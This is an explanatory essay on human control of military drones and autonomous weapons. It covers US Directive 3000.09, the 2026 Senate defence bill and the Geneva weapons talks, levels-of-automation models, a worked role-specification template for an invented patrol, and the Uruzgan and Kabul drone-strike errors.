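- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

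Under the third exemption, the patrol aircraft could carry an automatic system that shoots down incoming missiles, and senior officials would not need to approve it. They would need to approve the same system if it were used to attack trucks. The exemption assumes that an operator is supervising the system, but no one can do so once the aircraft loses its data link. An armed force would have to decide separately whether the system stays on in that case.

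When the military need is urgent, the reviewing officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The rules on interfaces, testing and the law of war still apply, but a waiver removes the senior officials' check on whether developers followed them, at a time when work is rushed.

### A human in the loop is not required

The directive does not require a human in the loop, though American officials sometimes speak as if it did. It prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and "human judgment" can mean an informed decision that somebody makes before the weapon starts searching for a target. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the requirement a myth and says that the drafters left out the phrase "human in the loop" on purpose. He co-wrote the 2015 analysis of meaningful human control and later worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive,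 so he knows what the drafters intended, but he is also defending his own office's work.

Horowitz's first example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly but can switch it to automatic if more missiles are coming in than a person could handle. The commander who authorises its use and the sailor who switches it to automatic both exercise judgment, although neither chooses which missiles it shoots at.

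Horowitz then imagines an air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its target after launch, in an area where jamming has cut communications. A commander has authorised force and a pilot has launched the missile, but nobody can overrule it afterwards. In another example, an uncrewed combat aircraft has permission to attack enemy bombers in a war zone and fires when it identifies them. Here the human decision is a mission order, and Horowitz holds the commander who gave it responsible for the results.

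Article 36 would accept the Phalanx more readily than the uncrewed aircraft, because it wants a fresh human decision for each attack and considers general mission parameters insufficient. The law of war is less clear-cut. A bomber in flight is a military objective by its nature, it is hard to confuse with anything civilian at close range, and there are few bystanders at 10,000 metres, so a commander can do most of the verification in advance. None of this is true of a truck. Horowitz similarly says that an autonomous tank would probably need much more oversight, and that autonomy is easier to justify the "cleaner" the battlefield is. The directive doesn't make this a rule, so the reviewing officials have to notice the difference themselves.

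According to Horowitz, the US government opposes the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons get, let alone unguided ones. This is a fair objection to some versions of the standard, but it is much weaker against the version Horowitz proposed with Scharre, which trained crews can satisfy even with missiles they can't recall. American policy insists on a human in the loop only for nuclear weapons, where the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review requires one for all actions critical to the president's decisions on their use.

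### The directive and the Senate bill in 2026

In June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite the directive, a deadline that passed on September 3. The Arms Control Association still treated the 2023 text as current in its July/August issue. Anyone applying the directive should check whether a newer version has replaced it.

Congress has meanwhile been working on rules that a president couldn't change by memorandum. On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027. As the Arms Control Association describes it, the draft would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, along with the review process from the directive. It would also spell out what a system needs:

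- supervision by human operators;
- a way to intervene or terminate;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in control;
- records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The last item would let investigators find out what data the patrol's software used if it recommended the wrong truck. They need to know this before they can decide whether the operator should have noticed the error. The committee also wants a central repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

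The provision on intervention could be stricter than the directive, depending on how the final text defines the system. If the provision applies to each weapon after launch, Horowitz's missile would not comply, because nobody can overrule it. If it applies to the larger system, including the aircraft and its crew, it may be enough that a person could have refused to launch.

The committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. Its Republican majority also accepted the provisions on human control, which largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The bill would prohibit autonomous systems and AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would still allow AI to help with nuclear targeting. The Pentagon's testing office would have to confirm that weapons work as expected against a realistic enemy, in the same year that the department's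 budget request cut the office's funds by two thirds.

These requirements come from a committee draft and remain a proposal unless they appear in the enacted bill. The Senate and the House of Representatives have to pass a common text and can drop provisions along the way.

### The November 2026 conference in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already has five protocols on particular types of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

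After 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts adopted a report on September 4, 2026. It contains elements of a possible agreement, including a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system and a requirement for control and human judgment. An automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records delegates' reactions. Italy's delegate noted that people may exercise this judgment and control "directly or indirectly". Austria complained that a few delegations had caused last-minute deletions and fundamental changes. Panama regretted the lack of guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice, which is the part an operator would need most.

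Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate for 25 days and have a draft protocol ready in 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, a coalition of 50 states, including France and Germany, called on October 22 for a strict negotiating mandate. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days a year and a draft by 2028.

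The conference opened on November 16 and ended in the early hours of Saturday, November 21. Løvold (2026), who works for a group that wants a treaty, describes the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the other phrase was gone.

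The experts have two years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an instrument. States will decide only after that whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The previous mandate, quoted by the United Nations (2025), was to "consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument, so the new one at least calls for a complete text. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the Swiss hosts called it a "significant step forward", while the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots criticized a "watered-down mandate". The step forward is real but small, because any state that dislikes the text in 2028 can block it.

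### Where governments and the Red Cross stand

The United States favours voluntary norms. In September its delegate praised the experts' paragraphs on control and human judgment and asked for several more years of work, including voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. This position is consistent with the directive, which relies on each armed force to judge what is appropriate.

Russia's delegate said that human control was important for complying with the law of war, but that states should choose its forms and methods themselves. He saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. Under that approach, a government could describe almost any arrangement as human control, and other countries would have no agreed standard for objecting.

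Supporters of a treaty argue that the existing rules were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria also warned that many national interpretations would weaken the law. Support for a treaty is broad, but counts of supporting states vary by source. The campaigners' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* includes states that are merely open to negotiating.

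The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps victims of war, wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. In June the ICRC (2026) asked states to use the conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol. The ICRC and the UN want to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects the operator can't predict, and those that target people (JURIST, *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026). A patrol aircraft that searched for armed men on its own would fall under the second prohibition, however accurate it was. JURIST reports that after the conference the ICRC said it "regrets" the failure to agree on a clear and immediate negotiating mandate.

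The United Kingdom stands between these camps. It did not back the 50-state call, but in September it supported a new mandate that would build on the experts' report. Its Ministry of Defence has said since 2022 that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean real-time supervision or limits people set beforehand. The UN experts' draft in early 2026 used much the same wording, according to ThePrint. Unlike American policy, British policy explicitly rules out weapons without such involvement. In practice the difference may be slight, because a commander's decision to confine a weapon to one area for one hour could satisfy both policies.

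Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. Willing governments did this with the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, after consensus talks had produced too little. South Africa, India and South Korea warned in September against splitting the discussion in this way, because major powers may stay out, as the United States and Russia have with both earlier treaties.

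## How should an operator's role be written down?

None of these rules specifies who decides what on a particular flight, so somebody has to write that down before takeoff. A rating such as "level 5 autonomy", like the label "in the loop", suits a single decision better than a whole aircraft. Scales of this kind go back to the 1970s.

### The ten levels

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of how people remotely operate the arms and sensors of undersea vehicles. The scale grades the ways a person and a computer can share a decision. Most people now use the wording of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), which is roughly as follows.

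| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts unaided |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
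| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

The biggest step is from 5 to 6, because it changes what silence means. If the pilot is busy on the radio, a level 5 system waits and a level 6 system goes ahead. From level 7 upwards, the steps mostly concern what the person finds out afterwards. (Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale for the use of force is coarser. Their level 3 is roughly level 5 here, and their level 4 is roughly level 6.)

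On the invented patrol, the autopilot corrects for wind and displays what it has done, which is level 7. Software picks out a few suspicious vehicles on the video for the crew to choose from, which is level 3. The pilot decides to release the missile without any help, which is level 1. The average is about 4, which describes none of these three tasks. An officer told that a "level 4" aircraft is overhead still doesn't know whether it can fire by itself.

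### Four kinds of function

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divide the work a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each class to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The ten levels of automation apply mainly to the third class, deciding what to do.

This gives the aircraft a profile instead of a single number. When the crew follows the truck, the camera tracks it automatically, so acquisition is highly automated. Software labels the truck as a probable weapons carrier and an analyst checks the label, so analysis is partly automated. The commander decides without a recommendation from a computer. After release, the missile steers itself towards a laser spot that the sensor operator holds in place.

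The profile also shows where software may have made a decision that looks manual. If the label is wrong and nobody checks it, the commander chooses freely but on the basis of a machine's mistake. For this reason, Parasuraman and colleagues want designers to judge automation first by its effects on people, and then by its reliability and the consequences of errors. They point out that automation changes a person's work rather than simply removing some of it. A pilot with an autopilot no longer has to steer, but has to notice when the autopilot's plan stops making sense.

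David Kaber, an engineer at North Carolina State University, has criticised this family of models. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists several objections, including that levels "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes". Kaber also proposes that the models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply, agree with much of this critique. The four classes are therefore a decent checklist for describing a system, but a poor way to predict how its crew will perform. They also leave out who is responsible, which is what a written role most needs to specify.

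### Which decisions must people keep?

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, proposes a rule that only people make moral decisions. A moral decision is any decision that affects human values, including privacy and freedom as well as physical safety. Choosing how low to fly over a village is therefore a moral decision even if the aircraft is unarmed.

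A machine may still carry out a moral decision that a person has already made. The crew chooses a guided torpedo's target before launch, for example. The case is less clear for a naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain type of ship, or for an unmanned boat with orders to neutralise anything it classifies as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues concede that there is no sharp boundary. Experts have to judge how much freedom the machine has to interpret its orders.

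To put the rule into practice, they use team design patterns, which are reusable diagrams of who does what and in which order. Their main example is a surveillance drone that may come across civilians. Flying low gives a thorough search, while flying high protects people's privacy. The work can be divided in several ways:

- The drone searches alone while a person monitors it. If civilians appear, the person takes over and chooses the altitude.
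- Before the mission, a person forbids low flight over civilians, and the drone obeys.
- A person sets the rule beforehand and also has the final say when the situation comes up.
- The drone recognises that a situation is morally sensitive and alerts a person, who decides.

Deciding on the spot allows the use of current information but may leave no time to think, while deciding earlier leaves plenty of time but means knowing less about the circumstances. The TNO researchers favour making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for last-minute changes. They also warn against handing a problem to someone who has had no chance to understand it, since that person was never really in control but will probably get the blame.

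In the second pattern, the person makes the value judgement, but the drone still determines who is a civilian and can follow the person's instructions only if it gets this right. The paper doesn't discuss this weakness, although its definition of human control rules out "any autonomous machine behavior that influences the decision's outcome", and a faulty classifier clearly influences the outcome. A written description of the operator's role therefore also has to state who checks the classification and how often it is wrong.

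The TNO team also invited eight soldiers to try working with robots in virtual reality. The soldiers walked on a treadmill as they searched for victims of an explosion in a block of flats, accompanied by an unarmed, dog-shaped robot with abilities that the team expected to exist in about eight years. Several soldiers said that human control was important to them, but not if it meant approving many of the robot's activities. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing.

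One simulation with eight people can't show which design works best, and it didn't test the team's patterns because the team had not yet committed to any of them. The complaints are still useful to anyone writing a specification. Having to approve everything will soon become a chore, and an operator who can't see what the machine is doing has little basis for stepping in.

### A template for one task

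A role specification states in writing, for one task, who decides, on what information, within what time, and what the machine does if nobody answers. The template below is a synthesis, not an official form. It turns the five working conditions for meaningful control into entries a crew can look up, and adds a default action and a record.

| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Task | One decision or action, and where it begins and ends |
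| Person who decides | The post, and the name of whoever holds it on each shift |
| Information needed | What that person must know, and how recent it must be |
| Time available | How long the person has before a refusal comes too late |
| What the machine may do alone | The permitted actions, with limits on place and duration |
| How to intervene | Which control to use, and how soon it takes effect |
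| Default behaviour | What the system does when no valid command arrives |
| Record kept | What the machine proposed, on what data, who decided, and when |

The operator needs information about the machine as well as the outside world. *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration, calls for automated systems to tell users their operating mode, intent, function and output, and to report failures. A pilot who knows the weather but not which route the autopilot is following can't sensibly decide what to do about either.

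The fifth field describes a permission state, the set of actions the software may carry out at a given moment without new human input. This state changes during a flight. For example, the software can move the camera freely on the way to the patrol area, but might need permission to move it once the sensor operator is tracking a truck.

Default behaviour is usually the hardest field to fill in. An aircraft has to fly somewhere, so the default can't be "do nothing". It also can't include "ask the commander", because it has to work when the people who wrote it are unreachable.

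### The patrol and its first entry

The invented patrol lasts 20 hours. The aircraft spends two hours flying out, sixteen over a patrol area of 60 by 40 kilometres, and two flying home. A road with several villages crosses the area and ends at a town. The aircraft carries a camera, a radio relay for troops on the ground and two laser-guided missiles. Four home crews, each with a pilot and a sensor operator, take turns of about five hours, and a mission coordinator assists them.

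Seven hours into the flight, a thunderstorm appears 20 kilometres ahead in the aircraft's path, and the route software proposes moving the patrol circle west. At 300 kilometres an hour, the aircraft would reach the storm in four minutes, but it has to begin turning five kilometres before the storm, which leaves three minutes. The planners have given the pilot two of those minutes to answer, so that the aircraft still has one minute to act if no answer comes.

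| Field | Entry for route changes |
|---|---|
| Task | Change the route within the patrol area, except on a lost link |
| Person who decides | The pilot on shift; the commander, if the change would cut the troops' radio relay or lose sight of a target |
| Information needed | Current position, fuel, weather and air traffic; which villages the new route crosses; what the camera and relay would lose |
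| Time available | Two minutes from the proposal |
| What the machine may do alone | Follow the approved route; turn briefly to avoid a collision, then return to it |
| How to intervene | One switch cancels any automatic turn; the command arrives after about a quarter of a second |
| Default behaviour | Stay on the approved route; if the storm blocks it, fly to the nearest clear holding point that the commander approved before takeoff |
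| Record kept | The proposal and its weather data, the answer, the name of the person who gave it, the times, and the route flown |

Even this seemingly harmless task involves two of the ten levels. The software needs approval to carry out its own proposal (level 5), but it may fly to an approved holding point by itself and report afterwards (level 7). The entry also shows a conflict that a hurried pilot could miss. Moving west keeps the aircraft safe but may leave troops without a radio, and they would want to know that beforehand.

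The planners also need rules for shift changes. If the storm appears while one pilot is briefing the next, each may assume the other is answering. To prevent this, the outgoing pilot can keep the decision until the incoming pilot says aloud that they have taken over. The planners should also write in the route entry that approving a new route never changes what the weapons are allowed to do.

### Orders that a machine can read

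A specification on paper has no effect on the autopilot until somebody turns it into software, and something may get lost on the way. The US Naval Postgraduate School in California has worked on this problem since the 1990s, beginning with small robot submarines. In Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, the approach has three steps:

1. Write the mission orders in a form that both people and machines can read.
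2. Use software to check that the orders are clear and don't contradict each other.
3. Run the mission in a simulator, then revise the orders and repeat until they are ready.

Planners first break the mission into phases. Each phase can end in success, failure or an exception, and the planners must decide in advance what follows in each case. If a launch succeeds, the vehicle moves on to the next phase, and if it fails, the vehicle tries to fix the problem. An exception sends the vehicle to a phase in which it holds or waits for instructions. The planners then write the orders in a command language that software can convert into the languages of many different vehicles.

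For the second step, they translate the orders into an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines each term and its relation to the others. Logic software can then check the orders for contradictions. On the patrol, it could find that an approved holding point lies inside a zone that another order forbids the aircraft to enter. It couldn't detect mistyped coordinates for a hospital, because a false statement can be consistent with all the others.

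Brutzman and colleagues applied the method to four naval missions: recovering a sailor overboard, staying with a lifeboat, stopping pirates, and responding to a decoy. In the last and hardest mission, an enemy makes a hospital ship emit a warship's radio and radar signals. A swarm of robots attacks the wrong ship if the defenders' orders call for an immediate reaction, but there is no automatic counterattack if the orders require a person to confirm the identification and authorise lethal force.

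The scenario is a good argument for requiring confirmation, but it doesn't show that the software can recognize a decoy. The person has to do that, and needs better evidence than the same false signals. A camera image of a white ship with red crosses would help a lot.

The team used the four missions to derive four qualifications for unmanned systems, similar to those sailors earn. The lowest covers lifesaving close to the human commander, and the highest covers lethal force where an enemy is trying to deceive the vehicle. This again gives each vehicle a single rating, but at least the rating refers to missions that people can picture. The team also wants orders to carry digital signatures so that a vehicle can reject a forged one.

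Brutzman and colleagues demonstrated that planners can write orders in this form, check their logic and play them out in a simulator. Their conclusion that human control over long distances and times is now possible, even when an enemy is interfering, goes further than this evidence. In an undated project summary, also titled *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman describes the concepts as "demonstrated in tests and simulation", with field experiments still to come. The weapons maker Raytheon paid for the 2020 study and employed one of its three authors. The method is still useful for catching contradictions before takeoff, probably at low cost.

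### Testing the states and the moves between them

Once the orders are in software, testers must check whether the aircraft behaves as the specification requires. Directive 3000.09 provides two terms for this. An operating state is a variable or set of variables that reflects the system's status. A state transition matrix is a table of the moves the system can make from one state to another. The directive gives no example of a matrix, but a very simple one for the patrol might look like this:

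| From ↓ / to → | Watching | Ready to fire | Lost link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | – | Only after the commander authorises an attack and the pilot arms a missile | Whenever the link drops |
| Ready to fire | When the pilot disarms the missile or the authorisation expires | – | Whenever the link drops |
| Lost link | When the link returns and the pilot has taken control | Never directly | – |

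Testers have to check forbidden actions as well as permitted ones. They might try to arm a missile without the commander's authorisation, or let the authorisation expire while the pilot is reaching for the trigger. They also need separate tests for how permissions return after a lost link.

Real matrices are far bigger. If the status consists of n yes-or-no variables, such as whether the link is up and whether a missile is armed, there are N = 2ⁿ possible states and N × (N − 1) possible moves between them. Four variables give 16 states and 240 moves, and ten give 1,024 states and more than a million moves. Many of the combinations are impossible or harmless, but somebody has to work out which.

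Software updates make the job harder. Suppose an update lets the aircraft shift its circle automatically to keep a moving truck in view. This is a new operating state, and the department requires extra tests tailored to it to find out how the system behaves in that state. The update may also create new moves, such as an armed aircraft following a truck towards the town without anyone choosing to send it there. A test of the camera and autopilot alone wouldn't reveal this. Under the directive, a changed matrix "may require" a new operational test of the whole system. The Pentagon's testing office decides when these rules apply.

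The directive also requires tests against an enemy who adapts. It counts jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding a system false signals) as causes of failure, alongside software bugs and human error, and calls for repeated cyber testing. For the route entry, testers could send the aircraft a false position that shows it still inside the patrol area after it has left, forge the pilot's approval, or jam the link during the two minutes the pilot has to answer. The specification gives the correct response in advance, so the testers can't decide afterwards that whatever the aircraft did was fine.

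Passing every test still leaves considerable doubt about an aircraft's failure rate. If the aircraft completes n independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate p compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives a p of about 3/n. After 300 perfect trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in a hundred. This limit applies only to conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy will look for different ones. The department therefore also requires monitoring after a weapon enters service, to detect changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing.

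People are harder to test than software, but the TNO team proposes three measures: whether operators feel in control, whether they had the expertise, time and awareness to decide well, and whether they later consider the team's decisions ethical. The first measure can mislead, because an operator who approves everything by reflex may still feel in control. The second is closest to what a role specification is meant to ensure, and testers can check it by stopping a simulation and asking the pilot which villages the new route crosses.

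The answers may be excellent in a two-hour trial with a rested crew and much worse at four in the morning, in the eighteenth hour of a patrol. Crews also change as they get used to a machine. Van Diggelen and colleagues call how people and learning machines adapt to each other a "wicked problem". A pilot who has seen 500 good route proposals will probably read the next one less carefully, and that's hard to reproduce in a test before the first flight.

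## How much control do intelligence and relay missions need?

Many people assume, reasonably up to a point, that an aircraft needs far less human control if it only watches or relays radio messages. A crew that follows the wrong truck can go back to the right one, and anyone who doubts what a video shows can watch it again. Department of Defense policy fits this view, since Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms, even fully autonomous ones.

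Other people act on what an intelligence aircraft sends them. In two of the best-documented mistakes of the American drone war, crews and analysts misdescribed what they saw, and civilians died as a result. A relay aircraft may be the only connection between an armed vehicle and the person who can stop it.

### Four jobs in watching a road

An intelligence mission consists of flying the aircraft, pointing the sensor, labelling what appears on the screen, and passing the label on. A different person or program can do each task.

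Flying mistakes mostly waste time, though a low aircraft can also frighten people or invade their privacy. Where the sensor points matters more, because nobody sees what lies outside its view. From six kilometres away, a camera with a one-degree field of view covers a strip about 100 metres wide. If the camera is following a truck, a school bus 300 metres behind won't appear in the image.

Labelling what a sensor shows can turn a surveillance mission into a targeting error. On the invented patrol, the sensor operator sees a truck with long objects under a tarpaulin. An analyst types "truck carrying weapons", and headquarters reads this as a "weapons delivery". The last two descriptions are inferences, but in a message they look as factual as the operator's observation. Weapons on board would make the truck a lawful target, so the analyst has supplied the claim that an attack would depend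 on, perhaps without knowing that anyone was considering one.

### Uruzgan, February 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, US special forces and Afghan troops landed near Khod, a village in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province, to look for a bomb factory. The crew of an American gunship spotted three vehicles approaching but couldn't tell whether the passengers had weapons. The air controller with the troops sent a Predator, an older and smaller drone than the Reaper, to find out. Its crew was in Nevada, while image analysts in Florida watched the same video and commented by text chat.

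At about 5:37 the analysts reported at least one child near a vehicle. The pilot complained that they hadn't written "possible child", and soon told the controller that there were two "possible children". *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021), a study of the transcripts for Article 36, points out that the crew had no authority to change the analysts' calls. According to *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the geographer Derek Gregory's minute-by-minute reconstruction on Geographical Imaginations, the pilot later told investigators that the crew said "possible" when it wasn't sure of a call. This habit merged the analysts' opinion with the crew's, when the controller needed to hear that the analysts saw children and the crew didn't.

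Two hours later, the controller asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed about twelve, the pilot reported "potential adolescents", and the analysts agreed. The controller replied that someone of 12 or 13 with a weapon is just as dangerous. Holder notes that the exchange took about two minutes and that only the wording changed in that time.

Reports of weapons became more alarming as they were passed on. At 5:34 the crew and the analysts had seen one "possible weapon". At 5:36, Geographical Imaginations reports, a special forces operations centre logged a message that the drone had positively identified 43 to 55 people carrying weapons. The ground commander then asked for helicopters as a precaution, but their crews were told it was an emergency, with 35 to 50 Taliban and trucks carrying heavy weapons. An inexperienced captain was keeping the log at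 the operations centre while the three more senior officers slept.

At about 8:46 two helicopters destroyed all three vehicles. By then the convoy was 21 kilometres from Khod and had been driving west for almost three hours. The passengers were unarmed civilians from the Hazara minority who were travelling together for safety.

U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured among the more than 30 civilians in the vehicles. (Holder gives the military's internal count as 15 or 16 dead.) Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that the drone crew had reported inaccurately and had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was harmless. He also faulted the command posts for failing to give the ground commander evidence and analysis showing that the vehicles were no threat. The NATO commander, General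 Stanley McChrystal, reprimanded four officers, admonished two junior officers, and asked the Air Force to investigate the crew.

McHale concluded that passing on the analysts' assessments could have prevented the strike. That may be right, but the analysts also made mistakes, and wrongly confirmed two weapons. The task was also slanted. The controller had called the vehicles "bad" before the Predator arrived, and asked its crew to look for weapons. When the camera showed cold spots on the passengers' chests, the pilot took them for weapons hidden under clothing. Holder argues that everyone was looking for grounds to attack instead of asking who the passengers were. One incident can't show how common this is, but a crew ordered to find weapons will easily see an empty-handed man as a reason to keep looking. It would have been better to order the crew to find out who was in the vehicles.

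The Predator had one missile left and never fired it, so an unarmed aircraft with the same crew could have done as much harm.

### Kabul, August 2021

In late August 2021, American forces were evacuating people through Kabul airport. An attack there on 26 August killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. Three days later, an American drone strike killed three men and seven children, all civilians. It hit a car driven by Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker.

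In the 36 hours before the strike, U.S. forces received more than 60 intelligence reports about imminent threats, some of them conflicting, according to General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Many mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. As many as six Reapers were watching a compound that analysts associated with ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, when a white Corolla pulled up. Crews watched the car for eight hours before the strike.

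| Time | What happened | How the Americans read it |
|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | The car stops at the compound and its passengers collect a bag | A link to ISIS-K |
| 14:00 to 15:47 | Men load the car at an aid group's office | They are loading explosives |
| 16:51 | The car backs into a courtyard three kilometres from the airport, and a man approaches it | He is a co-conspirator |
| 16:53 | A missile hits the car and a large fireball follows | Explosives in the car have gone off |

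The fireball most likely came from a propane tank behind the car, so the evidence that seemed to prove the strike right was probably mislabeled too.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part directly. The public summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2021), blames "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" and finds no violation of law. Human Rights Watch (2021) disputes the legal finding and says press investigations offer compelling evidence that the team missed feasible precautions. The full report is classified, so outsiders can't easily settle the dispute.

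Said thought the intelligence was probably sound and the mistake was connecting it to "that house and that car", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. McKenzie still believed that the first compound belonged to ISIS-K because militants fired rockets from there the next day. Once the team had linked the car to ISIS-K, it interpreted everything else on that assumption. According to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, "bad initial intel tends to compound".

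McKenzie insisted that this "was not a rushed strike", but he also said there had been no time to study the target's pattern of life, the daily routine of the people involved. These statements can both be true, since eight hours of video showed in great detail where the car went, but the team never found out who the driver was. More video wouldn't necessarily have helped.

The people who could have raised doubts had poor access to the people making the decision. The strike cell was in Qatar, and its supporting teams could add context only through a secure chat. A child was visible on the video two minutes before launch. Said described the child's presence as "100 percent not obvious" and recommended a review of how strike teams check for civilians.

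### Whose label is it?

Both strikes suggest that a named person should be responsible for the label, its uncertainty, any evidence against it, and the age of the information.

The label needs one owner, normally the analyst on shift. Others can disagree, and their disagreement should be sent with the label, but they can't reword it. If software proposes "weapons carrier", the label has no owner until a person has looked at the video and adopted it. People tend to trust such proposals too much.

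Anyone who relays a message has to pass on how uncertain it is. Suppose an attack depends on four labels, each with a 90 percent chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. In practice the errors often aren't independent. If a crew thinks boxes contain explosives only because the car already seemed suspicious, the explosives label adds no evidence, even though it looks like confirmation in the log.

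Evidence that a label is wrong is easy to lose because nobody is responsible for collecting it. An armed force could require analysts to write down what they would expect to see if the people they are watching were innocent. In Uruzgan, the answer might have included children, no visible weapons and a route that led away from the troops. Analysts could fall into the habit of typing "nothing to report" every time, so the requirement would work better if someone who had not made the original label had to answer.

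Finally, information goes out of date. A truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour that is out of view for five minutes could be anywhere within five kilometres, an area of nearly 80 square kilometres. When a similar truck appears, the crew has to identify it again. What the truck is carrying can also change while it is out of sight.

Labels on buildings seem more durable, which may be why people forget to check them. On 28 February 2026, a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed more than a hundred children. American military personnel had ignored warnings about old information in the target database, according to Σγούρδου (2026), who relayed CNN's reporting for HuffPost Greece. In July, lawmakers were still demanding that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026). No drone crew is known to have been involved, but a crew that receives a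 target from a database faces the same risk. Each database entry should show when someone last checked the information, as well as when someone last edited the file.

### What happens when a relay moves?

Most direct radio links to unmanned vehicles need a more or less clear line between the antennas. Over smooth ground, antennas h₁ and h₂ metres high can reach each other at up to about 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres. This is about 12 kilometres for two antennas on two-metre masts, and more than 300 kilometres between either of them and an aircraft at 6,000 metres, if the radios are powerful enough. An aircraft that receives signals from one antenna and retransmits them to the other can therefore greatly extend a link, or carry it over a hill.

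Suppose the troops on the invented patrol use the aircraft to control an armed ground vehicle in a valley. The aircraft is flying 6,000 metres above the valley floor. Between it and the vehicle is a ridge, which is two kilometres from the vehicle and rises 500 metres above it. By similar triangles, the aircraft has a line of sight to the vehicle from up to 6,000 × 2,000/500 = 24,000 metres away. It is now 18 kilometres away, within that range.

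The route software then proposes moving the patrol circle ten kilometres west, away from the valley, to avoid a storm, and the pilot accepts. At 300 kilometres an hour, the aircraft covers the remaining six kilometres in 72 seconds, and the ridge cuts the connection. The pilot may not notice, because the aircraft's own satellite link still works, and may not know that the vehicle exists. But the troops can no longer stop it. If it had been attacking under their supervision, the pilot's decision would have left it unsupervised.

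Directive 3000.09 would apply to the armed vehicle, but not to the relay aircraft if it were unarmed. If the vehicle reached the limits set for its attack, it would have to stop, because no operator could give it further input. The status feedback the directive requires ought to show whether a weapon's link depends on a relay that is about to leave.

An armed force should therefore settle three matters before takeoff.

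The patrol's entry for route changes already says that the commander decides on any move that would cut the relay. To follow this rule, the pilot needs a map of where the relay works, because nobody can calculate ridge angles during a storm.

On a shared link, commands that stop or disarm a weapon should go first. A 1,000-bit command takes only a ten-thousandth of a second to send at 10 million bits a second, but if it has to wait behind five seconds of video, a vehicle moving at 20 kilometres an hour travels another 28 metres. Other commands to armed vehicles come next, then urgent voice calls, then ordinary traffic. Video is harder to rank because operators need it to know when to stop. If capacity runs short, it makes sense to reduce the quality of other users' video before reducing the quality of video from armed vehicles.

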